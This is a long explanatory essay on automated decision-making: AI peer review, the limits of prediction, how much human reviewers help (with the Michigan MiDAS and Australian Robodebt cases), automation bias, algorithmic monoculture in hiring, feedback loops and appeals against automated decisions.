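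King said he had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, and the result threatens a service he helps to run, which makes it more striking. But the three editors judged only 10 pairs. That makes 30 comparisons, and 26 wins for the AI would give the 87%. The comparisons aren't independent, since all three editors may have agreed about an especially poor human review. Even if the AI had won 9 of 10 independent pairs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The 100% from GPT-5.5 covers many more papers, but one language model may be biased towards another's writing style.

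The paper has not been peer reviewed. More importantly, the editors chose the better review but did not check whether each criticism was correct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a study that checked criticisms individually. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours scoring 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. Parts of an AI review could still mislead an editor who prefers it overall.

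A much larger trial took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, where software reviewed papers in under a day. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but complained that the AI misread some equations and tables and struggled to tell serious problems from minor ones. The survey was optional, so its 5,834 responses may come from people with stronger opinions than most, and people at an AI conference may like AI more than other scientists do.

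### Does the more accurate judge deserve the job?

A company that finds its software more accurate than its staff still has to check which outcome the software was predicting. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that judges may care about things the software doesn't predict. A judge might worry more about violent crime than about missed hearings. If that judge relied on software that is excellent at predicting missed hearings, the judge could release a dangerous person who always turns up.

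Using medical costs as a stand-in for need is a similar mistake. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used American system that did this and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Healthcare providers had spent less on Black patients, so the software predicted lower costs for them. Because it predicted costs well, checking its predictions against future bills would not have revealed the problem.

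Even with the right target, the most accurate prediction available may be poor. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their families when the child was fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had nearly 13,000 pieces of information on more than 4,000 families, collected from the child's birth to the age of nine. Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results in 2020. Compared with guessing the average for everyone, the best models reduced the squared error by about 20% for grades and material hardship, and by about 5% for the other four outcomes.

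A 20% cut in squared error shrinks the typical error by only about 11%. If guessing the average typically missed a child's grade by 0.70 of a point, the best model would miss by about 0.63. A simple formula using four pieces of information did nearly as well as the best models, so a more sophisticated method probably wouldn't have helped much. Much of what happens to a family while a child is between nine and fifteen may depend on events that nobody could have recorded beforehand.

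Poor predictions can still be useful. A charity that can help 100 families will reach more of those in trouble by using a weak prediction than by choosing at random. But a prediction that is good enough for offering help may not be good enough for taking a child into care. If software gets 60% of such cases right and a social worker gets 55%, the decision should not rest on either prediction alone.

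Software can also become less accurate after it is tested, because it learns from the past while people, prices and habits change. A model trained on CVs people wrote themselves may misjudge well-written ones once most applicants use chatbots. Change of this kind also helped the news editor who beat the algorithm on breaking stories. People get out of date too, and a company can at least test its software on new cases every month. But those tests need a continuing supply of correct answers, which are harder to collect after the company dismisses the people who used to provide them.

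Finally, an accuracy figure counts all errors equally, even if some do more harm than others. Suppose moderators reviewing a batch of posts wrongly remove 20 and miss 80 that they should have removed. On the same batch, software wrongly removes 60 and misses 20, so it is more accurate, with 80 mistakes to the moderators' 100. But if a wrongful removal does three times as much harm as a miss, the moderators' mistakes do 20 × 3 + 80 = 140 units of harm and the software's do 60 × 3 + 20 = 200. Changing the software's threshold for removing posts might fix this, so a fair comparison would use the threshold that minimises the harm from the software's mistakes.

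### Predictions and choices

Past cases cannot establish how much weight X should give a reply, or that a wrongful removal is three times as bad as a miss, and being good at prediction is not a qualification for deciding either. In the bail study, the same software could have greatly reduced either missed hearings or the number of people in jail in New York. Choosing between these, or something in between, means deciding how many missed hearings must be prevented to justify keeping one more person in jail.

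Many of the tasks in this section are close to pure prediction. Whether a hotel review is fake or a borrower will repay has an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's values, so if software is reliably better at finding it, there is a strong case for using the software. But deciding whether footage of dead children should stay online because it documents a war requires a value judgement. A classifier can estimate what Meta's reviewers would say, but it is then predicting their value judgement, and they may never have considered a similar case.

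Peer reviewers face both kinds of question. They check whether calculations are wrong, which has a definite answer, and judge whether a paper is important enough to publish, which depends partly on what the journal is for. Despite his results, King asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be "deciding what's good science". He and Worthington think the most realistic reform would let some journals stop routinely using human reviewers. An editor would read the paper, the AI review and the author's reply, order a human review if necessary, and then decide.

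## Does a human reviewer change the outcome?

King and Worthington would leave the final decision about a paper to an editor. Many laws and companies also rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. How much that person helps depends on the same three numbers as the override rate: the software's error rate $e$, the share $d$ of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and the share $f$ of its correct outputs that the reviewer mistakenly changes. After review, the share of wrong results is

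$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f.$$

The first part counts the errors that the reviewer misses, and the second counts the new ones that the reviewer introduces.

Suppose software is wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases, and a company pays someone to review them all. The reviewer mistakenly changes 1% of the correct results. If they catch 20% of the software's errors, they fix 100 and introduce 95, so the number of wrong results falls only from 500 to 495, or 4.95%. If they catch 60%, they fix 300 and introduce the same 95, and the error rate falls to 2.95%.

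A reviewer of fixed ability becomes less useful as the software improves. If the software is wrong in 1% of 10,000 cases, the better of these two reviewers fixes 60 errors but adds 99, raising the error rate to 1.39%. The reviewer may still be worth having if the 60 errors fixed are wrongful dismissals and the 99 added are undeserved second chances for employees.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud cases

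Michigan has published figures for the same decision with and without a reviewer, which few organisations have done. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud and, in many cases, decide who was guilty of it. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, explains how the software worked.

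MiDAS flagged anyone who received both wages and benefits in the same quarter. If the employer hadn't said which weeks the wages covered, the software spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who earned $5,200 in four weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $400 every week, and so to have lied about being out of work.

MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, sometimes to an old address or to an online account that the person no longer checked. It treated anyone who didn't reply within 10 or 14 days as guilty of fraud. It did the same to people who denied lying but ticked "I needed the money" as their reason for thinking they were entitled to benefits. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount. Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, faced a demand for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. A contractor had recommended the automation to overcome the staff's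 reluctance to find people guilty of fraud.

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later re-examined its decisions. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of that review for people who had not appealed.

| Who handled the case | Fraud findings re-examined | Share reversed |
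|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Investigators seem to have halved the rate of wrongful findings, but the agency still reversed nearly 10,000 of the findings they handled. Most people whose findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to deceive anyone.

The comparison is much weaker than it looks, because nobody assigned cases to software or investigators at random. Many of the automatic findings rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, and the re-examination overturned all of those. The 85% may therefore be due more to one bad rule than to the lack of a human reviewer. Investigators could also make findings by following the same if-then rules as the software, without exercising any judgement.

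The split between the two groups is uncertain. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) put the number of cases with some staff involvement at about 28,000. Three months later, the number of cases referred to an investigator was 22,589. The court also records an agency estimate that about 14.8% of all findings were potentially automatic, whereas the table implies 64%.

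The table also leaves out everyone an investigator cleared. Suppose that, in both groups, 85 of every 100 people MiDAS flagged were innocent of fraud. Investigators who cleared no one guilty would have had to clear about 86% of the innocent to bring the share of wrongful findings down to 44%. But the published figures would also fit if investigators received stronger cases to begin with and cleared hardly anyone.

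Among the cases with staff involvement that the agency had re-examined by May 2017, 72% of reversals came from averaging wages over the quarter, a practice the federal government later disallowed. An investigator who saw an average of $400 a week couldn't tell whether the person had earned all the money in the first month. The employer's weekly records would have shown this, but the agency said employers often failed to provide them. In another 15% of reversals, the agency learned something new by contacting the claimant.

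In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Michigan has since launched a new benefits system, according to CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system*.

### How review becomes a formality

Michigan's investigators often lacked the one fact that would have exposed the mistake. Other reviewers have the facts but no time to read them.

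In June 2025 a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. The engineers submit each code change as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

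The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. These shares fell because the company was producing more changes, not because reviewers were making less effort. For every 100 changes it used to produce, it now produced 310. The number with a reviewer's comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without one rose from 61 to about 245.

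AI reviewers filled much of the gap in human review, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise. The AI may have caught what people would have caught, or quick human approvals may never have caught much. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, and a company with no limit on its AI use isn't typical. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations elsewhere, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code, and a study in which many AI-written changes got no review at all.

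Managers can make the shortage of time worse by setting targets. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared what welfare claimants had reported with their tax records and sent debt notices when the figures didn't match. Staff were supposed to check the notices. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EU institutions' privacy regulator, the EDPS, targets rewarded the number of notices and many employees processed them without a proper review. Cigna's doctors signed PxDx's denials in much the same way.

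Fear of blame also discourages reviewers from overruling the software, since they can't point to it if their own decision turns out to be wrong. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned this because they feared scrutiny from above. In Spain, an audit found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, though that figure alone can't show whether they were too deferential.

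A reviewer may also see a score without the reasons for it. A Wisconsin judge cited risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is secret, when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. The state's Supreme Court accepted this because the scores hadn't determined the sentence and judges were free to disagree with them. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) argues that this freedom is not enough, because a judge who doesn't know the reasons for a score can't tell how much weight to give it. For example, COMPAS includes questions about work and schooling, so a judge who knows that a defendant is unemployed can't tell how much the score already reflects this, and may count it twice.

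### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads people to act on wrong outputs and overlook problems the software failed to flag, which lowers $d$, the share of errors a reviewer catches. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is unwarranted distrust of software. It raises $f$ because the reviewer rejects correct results.

Researchers can measure automation bias by asking people for an answer, showing them the software's output and letting them answer again. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, explains that the clearest sign of the bias is a switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. Someone who keeps a wrong answer after seeing a correct one may be showing algorithm aversion.

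*What is Human in Judgment* (2026) uses a before-and-after test of this kind to compare people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants classify ten aircraft and receive advice that is sometimes wrong. The researchers vary whether they attribute the advice to an AI or a human analyst, because people may defer to any adviser who seems well trained.

Experienced professionals can be misled by an AI too. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when correcting them took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer.

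Many experiments probably exaggerate automation bias, because their participants have little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine of the studies it collected and no bias in four. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent.

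One experiment found both too much and too little trust in AI among the same group of professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in HR or banking in Italy and Germany. Each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had already done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers knew how well each had performed.

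About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had advice from an AI that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest had advice from one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. The biased AI shifted their decisions towards its bias, but they also overruled the fair AI to suit their own preferences. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, with Germans tending to prefer Germans and Italians tending to prefer Italians. Following the biased AI wasn't necessarily careless, because the researchers paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and the biased AI predicted this more accurately than the fair one in the researchers' tests.

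The European Commission's researchers first summarised the result by saying that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice" (EU Policy Lab, 2024). They later stressed that the professionals were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not its makers had designed it to be fair (EU Policy Lab, 2025). Both summaries can be true if the professionals followed each AI to the same small extent. A reviewer who ignores the software is also a poor safeguard, because the outcome then depends on their own prejudices.

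### When a reviewer makes a bad system look safe

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Ben Green's 2022 argument that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Such rules assume that people can supervise algorithms effectively, but Green found no good evidence that they can. A government agency can still use the promise of oversight to justify adopting flawed software. When the software harms someone, the agency can blame the person who should have caught the mistake instead of having to defend the software.

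The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who oversees an automated system a *moral crumple zone*, because they absorb the blame and protect the company and its technology, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching television on her phone. She was at fault, but the EDPS notes that US investigators also criticised Uber for not doing enough to make sure she was supervising the car. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails and then taking over in an emergency, and someone who approves hundreds of decisions a day has a similar job.

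Wilson and colleagues use *humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes a system sound safe by mentioning a "human in the loop" without explaining what the person does. "Human in the loop" suits a remote-controlled robot, where an operator reads the sensors and sends instructions back, but software that scores a benefit claim usually has no such loop. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. If the person has no evident effect, mentioning a "human in the loop" is probably humanwashing.

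The paper doesn't measure how often companies do this. Its evidence against oversight is also mixed, because the 2024 study it relies on, by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people and AI together sometimes did better than either alone. Removing the reviewer wouldn't satisfy the critics, since nobody would then be checking the same flawed software. Their argument is strongest when an organisation treats the reviewer as a substitute for testing the software. The EDPS takes one answer from the legal scholar Johann Laux, which is to make organisations justify using the software and publish tests of how well their reviewers perform.

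### Making review more effective

A company can often catch more errors with the same reviewers by giving them fewer cases. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 cases with 500 errors. It assumes that a quick look takes 30 seconds and catches 20% of errors, while a careful review takes five minutes and catches 60%. Each reviewer mistakenly changes 1% of correct results. The 1,000 cases with the most uncertain scores contain 300 of the errors.

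| Review | Hours of work | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Quick look at every case | 83 | 100 | 95 | 495 |
| Careful review of the 1,000 most uncertain cases | 83 | 180 | 7 | 327 |
| Careful review of every case | 833 | 300 | 95 | 295 |
| Two careful reviews of every case, where either reviewer can change the result | 1,667 | 420 | 189 | 269 |

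In 83 hours, the company can remove 173 errors by reviewing a tenth of the cases carefully, but only 5 by glancing at them all. Careful review leaves 9,000 people with no human review, so a law that requires a person in every case may push a company with a small budget to glance at all of them instead. Adding a second reviewer has limited benefit because two people also make nearly twice as many mistaken changes. The figures in the last row are based on the two working independently. If both see the software's answer first, they will tend to miss the same errors.

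He and colleagues recommend planning for this by setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and by choosing in advance which changes can skip human review. They based this advice on what went wrong at one company and did not test caseload limits.

Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the software's output. Some radiologists work this way, and the EDPS says it can reduce automation bias. It takes longer, because the reviewer has to assess every case from scratch. Comparing reviewers' first and final answers also shows the employer how often they abandon a correct judgement.

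To keep baggage screeners alert, airport software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. An employer that planted strong applications among those its software rejected could also use them to estimate $d$. If a reviewer caught 30 of 50, the best estimate of $d$ would be 60%, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. The EDPS recommends planting errors but gives no results for it, and wrongly rejected applications are much harder to spot than weapons in a scan.

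Finding out how often the software is wrong requires a blind check of a random sample of real cases, because planted errors don't show this. These audits usually happen after the decision, so they can improve the system but come too late for many of the people it has already harmed. People whose cases weren't sampled may never learn that the software got theirs wrong.

Researchers have tested explanations more directly, with mixed results. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong advice about antidepressants led to worse choices when it came with an easily understood explanation. Other studies found that explanations reduced blind trust, particularly on difficult tasks. The EDPS also cites research in which people who saw the software fail during training showed less automation bias.

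Employers can make overriding easier by removing extra forms and promising not to punish honest mistakes. The experiment with 2,784 people supports removing forms, because participants corrected more errors when it took less effort. The promise not to punish mistakes is mostly a recommendation. Participants in the Italian and German study asked for better guidance on when to overrule the AI, which would cost an employer little. Written permission to override may achieve nothing if managers discourage people from using it, as Poland's job advisers found.

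## What changes when one system decides every case?

When a recruiter wrongly rejects an application, the applicant misses out on one job, and a recruiter at another employer may judge the same application differently. If both employers use the same software with the same settings, the software will repeat the mistake.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and 1,000 good applicants apply to all ten. That makes 2,000 wrongful rejections. If the employers make their mistakes independently, applicants get two rejections each on average, and any given applicant has about a 1 in 10 million chance of being rejected by all ten. If the employers share one system, the error rate is still 20%, but 200 people get ten rejections each and the other 800 get none.

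Human recruiters make some of the same mistakes because they share some prejudices. Hedden and Raghavan point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

*Algorithmic monoculture* is when many decision-makers use the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every farmer plants the same crop. This comparison tends to make people worry about rare disasters. A shared algorithm can also do harm in normal conditions, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*.

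In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a vendor's algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. Suppose three applicants are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires, calculated with the Mallows model, a standard way of generating imperfect rankings.

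| | The other firm uses its recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 123.6, when it would have got 124.1 if both had kept their recruiters. The loss comes from the firm that hires second, which always gets the second choice on a shared ranking. If it used its own recruiter, it would often get that recruiter's first choice, who is a better applicant on average.

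The loss is less than half a percent, and it disappears if the algorithm is slightly better. Once the algorithm ranks the best applicant first 61% of the time, both firms gain by sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates the largest possible loss in a hiring model, concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But the totals in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model count only employers' gains, so they don't show how applicants fare.

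### Four million applications through one vendor

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) followed real applicants across employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, which assessed people through online games instead of CVs. Their data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in that role from random people in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and those who scored above 0.5 were marked "recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications fell below that threshold and were marked "do not recommend". A high score meant that an applicant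 played like existing staff, and the study had no data on whether such people did the job well.

The vendor only made recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues count "do not recommend" as a rejection, but they don't know what employers did with the recommendations. Their assumption is reasonable for most of these jobs, which received an average of 2,404 applications each, though some recruiters probably advanced applicants the vendor did not recommend. In earlier research on smaller pools, applicants in the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

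### Bias that disappears in the total

American regulators use a *four-fifths rule* to look for discrimination in hiring. A job shows *adverse impact* on a group if the group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group selected most often, and the gap is too large to be explained by chance. Across all the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The rate for Black applicants is 90% of the rate for white applicants, so the system as a whole passes.

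But overall recommendation rates can hide opposite biases in individual jobs. If software recommended 80% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants for one job, and the reverse for another job with the same applicants, the overall rates would be equal. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. More than a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions that disadvantaged them. If the models that showed adverse impact had recommended every group at the rate of the most successful group, Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations and Asian applicants 29,320 more.

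These differences appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. They don't prove illegal discrimination, because an employer may be able to justify a test that disadvantages one group. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, so the study probably missed some affected positions. New York City's guidance for its law on hiring tools includes a worked example that appears to merge data from different employers. An auditor who followed it could miss all the affected positions.

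### Rejected everywhere

*Systemic rejection* happens when every employer someone applies to turns them down. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% (about 3,600 people) got no recommendation. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten, 4% (about 21 people) got none, which is weaker evidence because the numbers are so small.

Some people would be rejected everywhere by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues compared the rate of systemic rejection with a *baseline of independence*. For a person who applied to firms X, Y and Z, the baseline is the chance that three randomly chosen applicants, one at each firm, would all be rejected. The actual rate was above the baseline for every number of applications. As a rough guide, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would 1 in 6,000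 of those who applied to ten. The study's baseline is more precise because it uses each position's actual rejection rate.

Bommasani and colleagues then applied the same test to an earlier experiment, in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies that did not all use the same vendor. The baseline predicted systemic rejection well in that experiment. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess systemic rejection in the pymetrics data may therefore come from having one vendor assess everyone.

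The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline's team designed the fictitious applications to be about equally appealing, which gave employers little to agree about. Real applicants vary in quality, so even ten recruiters working separately would tend to reject the same weak candidates. The pymetrics study had no independent measure of ability, so it can't distinguish agreement about a weak candidate from a repeated mistake about a good one.

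Still, part of the repetition was built into the system. The vendor stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so someone who played badly in January because of a headache would still be judged on those results when applying for jobs in the autumn. In rarer cases, different employers used exactly the same model.

Applying more widely would have helped. When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But people don't apply for every job, and when the simulation limited them to jobs connected to their own through shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to cut the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent. Even then, a recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter. The data also end in 2022, before language models became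 common in CV screening, and language models may repeat their mistakes more or less often than game-based assessments do.

### Does sharing a system shut more people out?

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture, although Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 proof that it can do harm. Their main argument is that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Even if every firm uses the same algorithm, the runner-up at one can be the first choice at the next, because the person who beat them has taken a job.

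This is correct as long as the number of jobs is fixed, but it matters which ten people miss out. Suppose with separate recruiters, six of the ten are weak applicants and four are good applicants who were unlucky. A more accurate shared algorithm leaves out eight weak applicants and two good ones. Employers gain, and so do the two good applicants who now get jobs.

Suppose everyone reapplies each year for five years. Separate recruiters might reject different good applicants each time, so 20 people would each lose a year's work. If the shared algorithm underrates the same two people every time, they each lose five years. The total loss halves, from 20 years to 10, but two people bear all of it. That could easily be worse, because long unemployment uses up savings, damages health and makes the next interview harder to get.

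Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent performance, and that separate algorithms can also exclude the same person year after year. Both points are fair. They also call a system that forwards one set of scores from firm to firm a "very strict version" of monoculture, but pymetrics came close to this by reusing game results for 330 days.

Sharing one algorithm can make selection less accurate. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, separate algorithms chose better ones than a single shared algorithm of the same quality, because together they had more information. A shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates chose the best candidates, though someone would still have to pay for those estimates. Competition limits the damage, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks.

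The argument about a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to every automated decision. There is no fixed number of accounts a platform can close or debts a welfare agency can tell people to repay, so a shared mistake can increase the number of people harmed.

### When decisions become training data

Software may never detect a mistake if its own decisions determine what data it gets next. This is called a *feedback loop*. Suppose 80% of graduates from Northside College do well in a job, compared with 70% from Southside. The software starts with records of ten past employees from each. By bad luck, only six from Northside did well, compared with seven from Southside, so the software recommends only Southside graduates.

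Employers hire 1,000 of them and about 700 do well, which makes the software look accurate. Northside's record stays at six out of ten because nobody hires its graduates any more. Employers have missed about 100 good hires, but their data doesn't show this. The same problem, known as selective labels, arises when a court jails a defendant, but here the missing outcomes also keep the software from learning.

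A college as good as Northside would start with six or fewer successes out of ten about 12% of the time. If five employers kept separate records, the chance that all five would see such a bad start would be about 1 in 39,000, so at least one would probably keep hiring from Northside and learn how good its graduates were. Hedden and Raghavan prove a general version of this result for systems that always choose whatever looks best so far, and call it perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They propose that software deliberately try uncertain options, as X does when it promotes a little-seen post in people's feeds. Employers would be harder to persuade, because they would have to pay each experimental hire's salary.

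Feedback loops can also direct too much attention at some people. Suppose 5% of benefit claims are fraudulent in each of two towns. An agency checks 500 claims in each and happens to find 30 frauds in one town and 20 in the other. If its software divides the next 1,000 checks in the same proportion, the first town will get 600 and the second 400, and the agency will probably find 30 and 20 frauds again. The second year's results seem to confirm the first's, although the towns are equally honest. An analyst could spot the mistake by dividing the second year's frauds by the number of checks, which would give 5% in both towns.

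### Learning the rule

People who learn what a system rewards can also aim for the reward directly, which is called *gaming*. Suppose a week of learning the tricks of one test adds 20 points to an applicant's score on that test alone, while a week of real training adds 5 points on every test. If the applicant applies to ten employers that each use a different test, the tricks add 20 points in total and the training adds 50. If all ten use the same test, the tricks add 200 points and the training still adds 50.

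Using different tests doesn't remove the temptation to learn tricks, because an applicant who needs only one job may do best by cramming for one employer's test. Hedden and Raghavan suggest averaging several tests into one shared score. With ten tests in the average, the tricks would add 2 points and the training would add 5.

Social media users can also game a ranking rule. X's ranking favours replies over likes, so someone who wants a bigger audience has a reason to start arguments. Keeping a rule secret makes it harder to game, but it can also hurt honest people. An applicant who doesn't know that hiring software misreads two-column CVs can't fix the layout.

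### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme checked welfare claims against tax records without using machine learning. It divided a person's yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. If that differed from what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*.

Australia's system averaged annual income across fortnights, so someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. Michigan's fraud software made the same mistake with quarterly wages.

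Compliance officers were supposed to investigate such discrepancies. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) reports that a royal commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people during the scheme's online phase. Without investigations to slow it, the scheme grew from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week by late 2016, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*.

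By the end of that year the scheme faced heavy public criticism, but the government kept it until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The scheme began about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards, according to the Australian Government's response to the commission. Roughly four-fifths of the reviews therefore came after the criticism, though not every review led to a false debt.

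Estimates of the number of people affected by Australia's Robodebt scheme range from about 400,000 to 526,000. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the commission linked the scheme to at least three suicides. The government had hoped to recover A$1.7 billion. It cancelled or refunded A$1.76 billion of debts, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*.

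People chose the rule that caused the error, and software let them repeat it quickly and often. According to The Independent, the royal commission revealed that officials went ahead with the scheme despite knowing it was unlawful. More staff would have helped only if the government had let them reject the averaged figure.

### One system, one repair

Because Robodebt was a single system, the government could also stop it everywhere with one decision. If thousands of officers had each developed the habit of averaging incomes, managers would have had to find and retrain them all.

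A single system is also easier to examine. Bommasani and colleagues could test the same 939 people on 495 models because software gives the same answer every time. Hundreds of recruiters could not each assess 939 strangers without getting tired or changing their minds. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination is easier to trace when outcomes depend on one ranking than when they depend on many algorithms and the order in which firms hire.

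However, organisations often make the repair late and under pressure. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 automated government systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand that authorities had cancelled, paused or banned. Authorities stopped 31 of these only after putting them into use. Critical or investigative press coverage played a part in 17 of those cases, and a government review or legal challenge in 18, with some overlap. The research began with stopped systems, so it can't show how many faulty ones are still running.

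A central repair can also go wrong everywhere at once, so it is safer to test a change on a small share of cases before extending it. Robodebt started with a limited release. If officials had compared a few hundred of those early debts with people's payslips, they would have seen that the averaging was wrong before the scheme reached 20,000 notices a week.

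## How can a person get an automated decision reversed?

Australia's government could end the Robodebt scheme with one decision, but ending it did not by itself refund anyone. A person wronged by an automated decision usually has to get their own case reopened. They have to learn that a decision was made, find out the reasons, reach someone who can change it and persuade that person to do so. The organisation then has to remedy the harm. An appeal can fail at any of these steps.

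### Finding out, and getting reasons

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (Recent Developments in European Consumer Law, 2025). An Austrian court ruled that the agency had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR requires. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, a second court didn't know what the agency had to disclose, so it asked the EU's Court of Justice.

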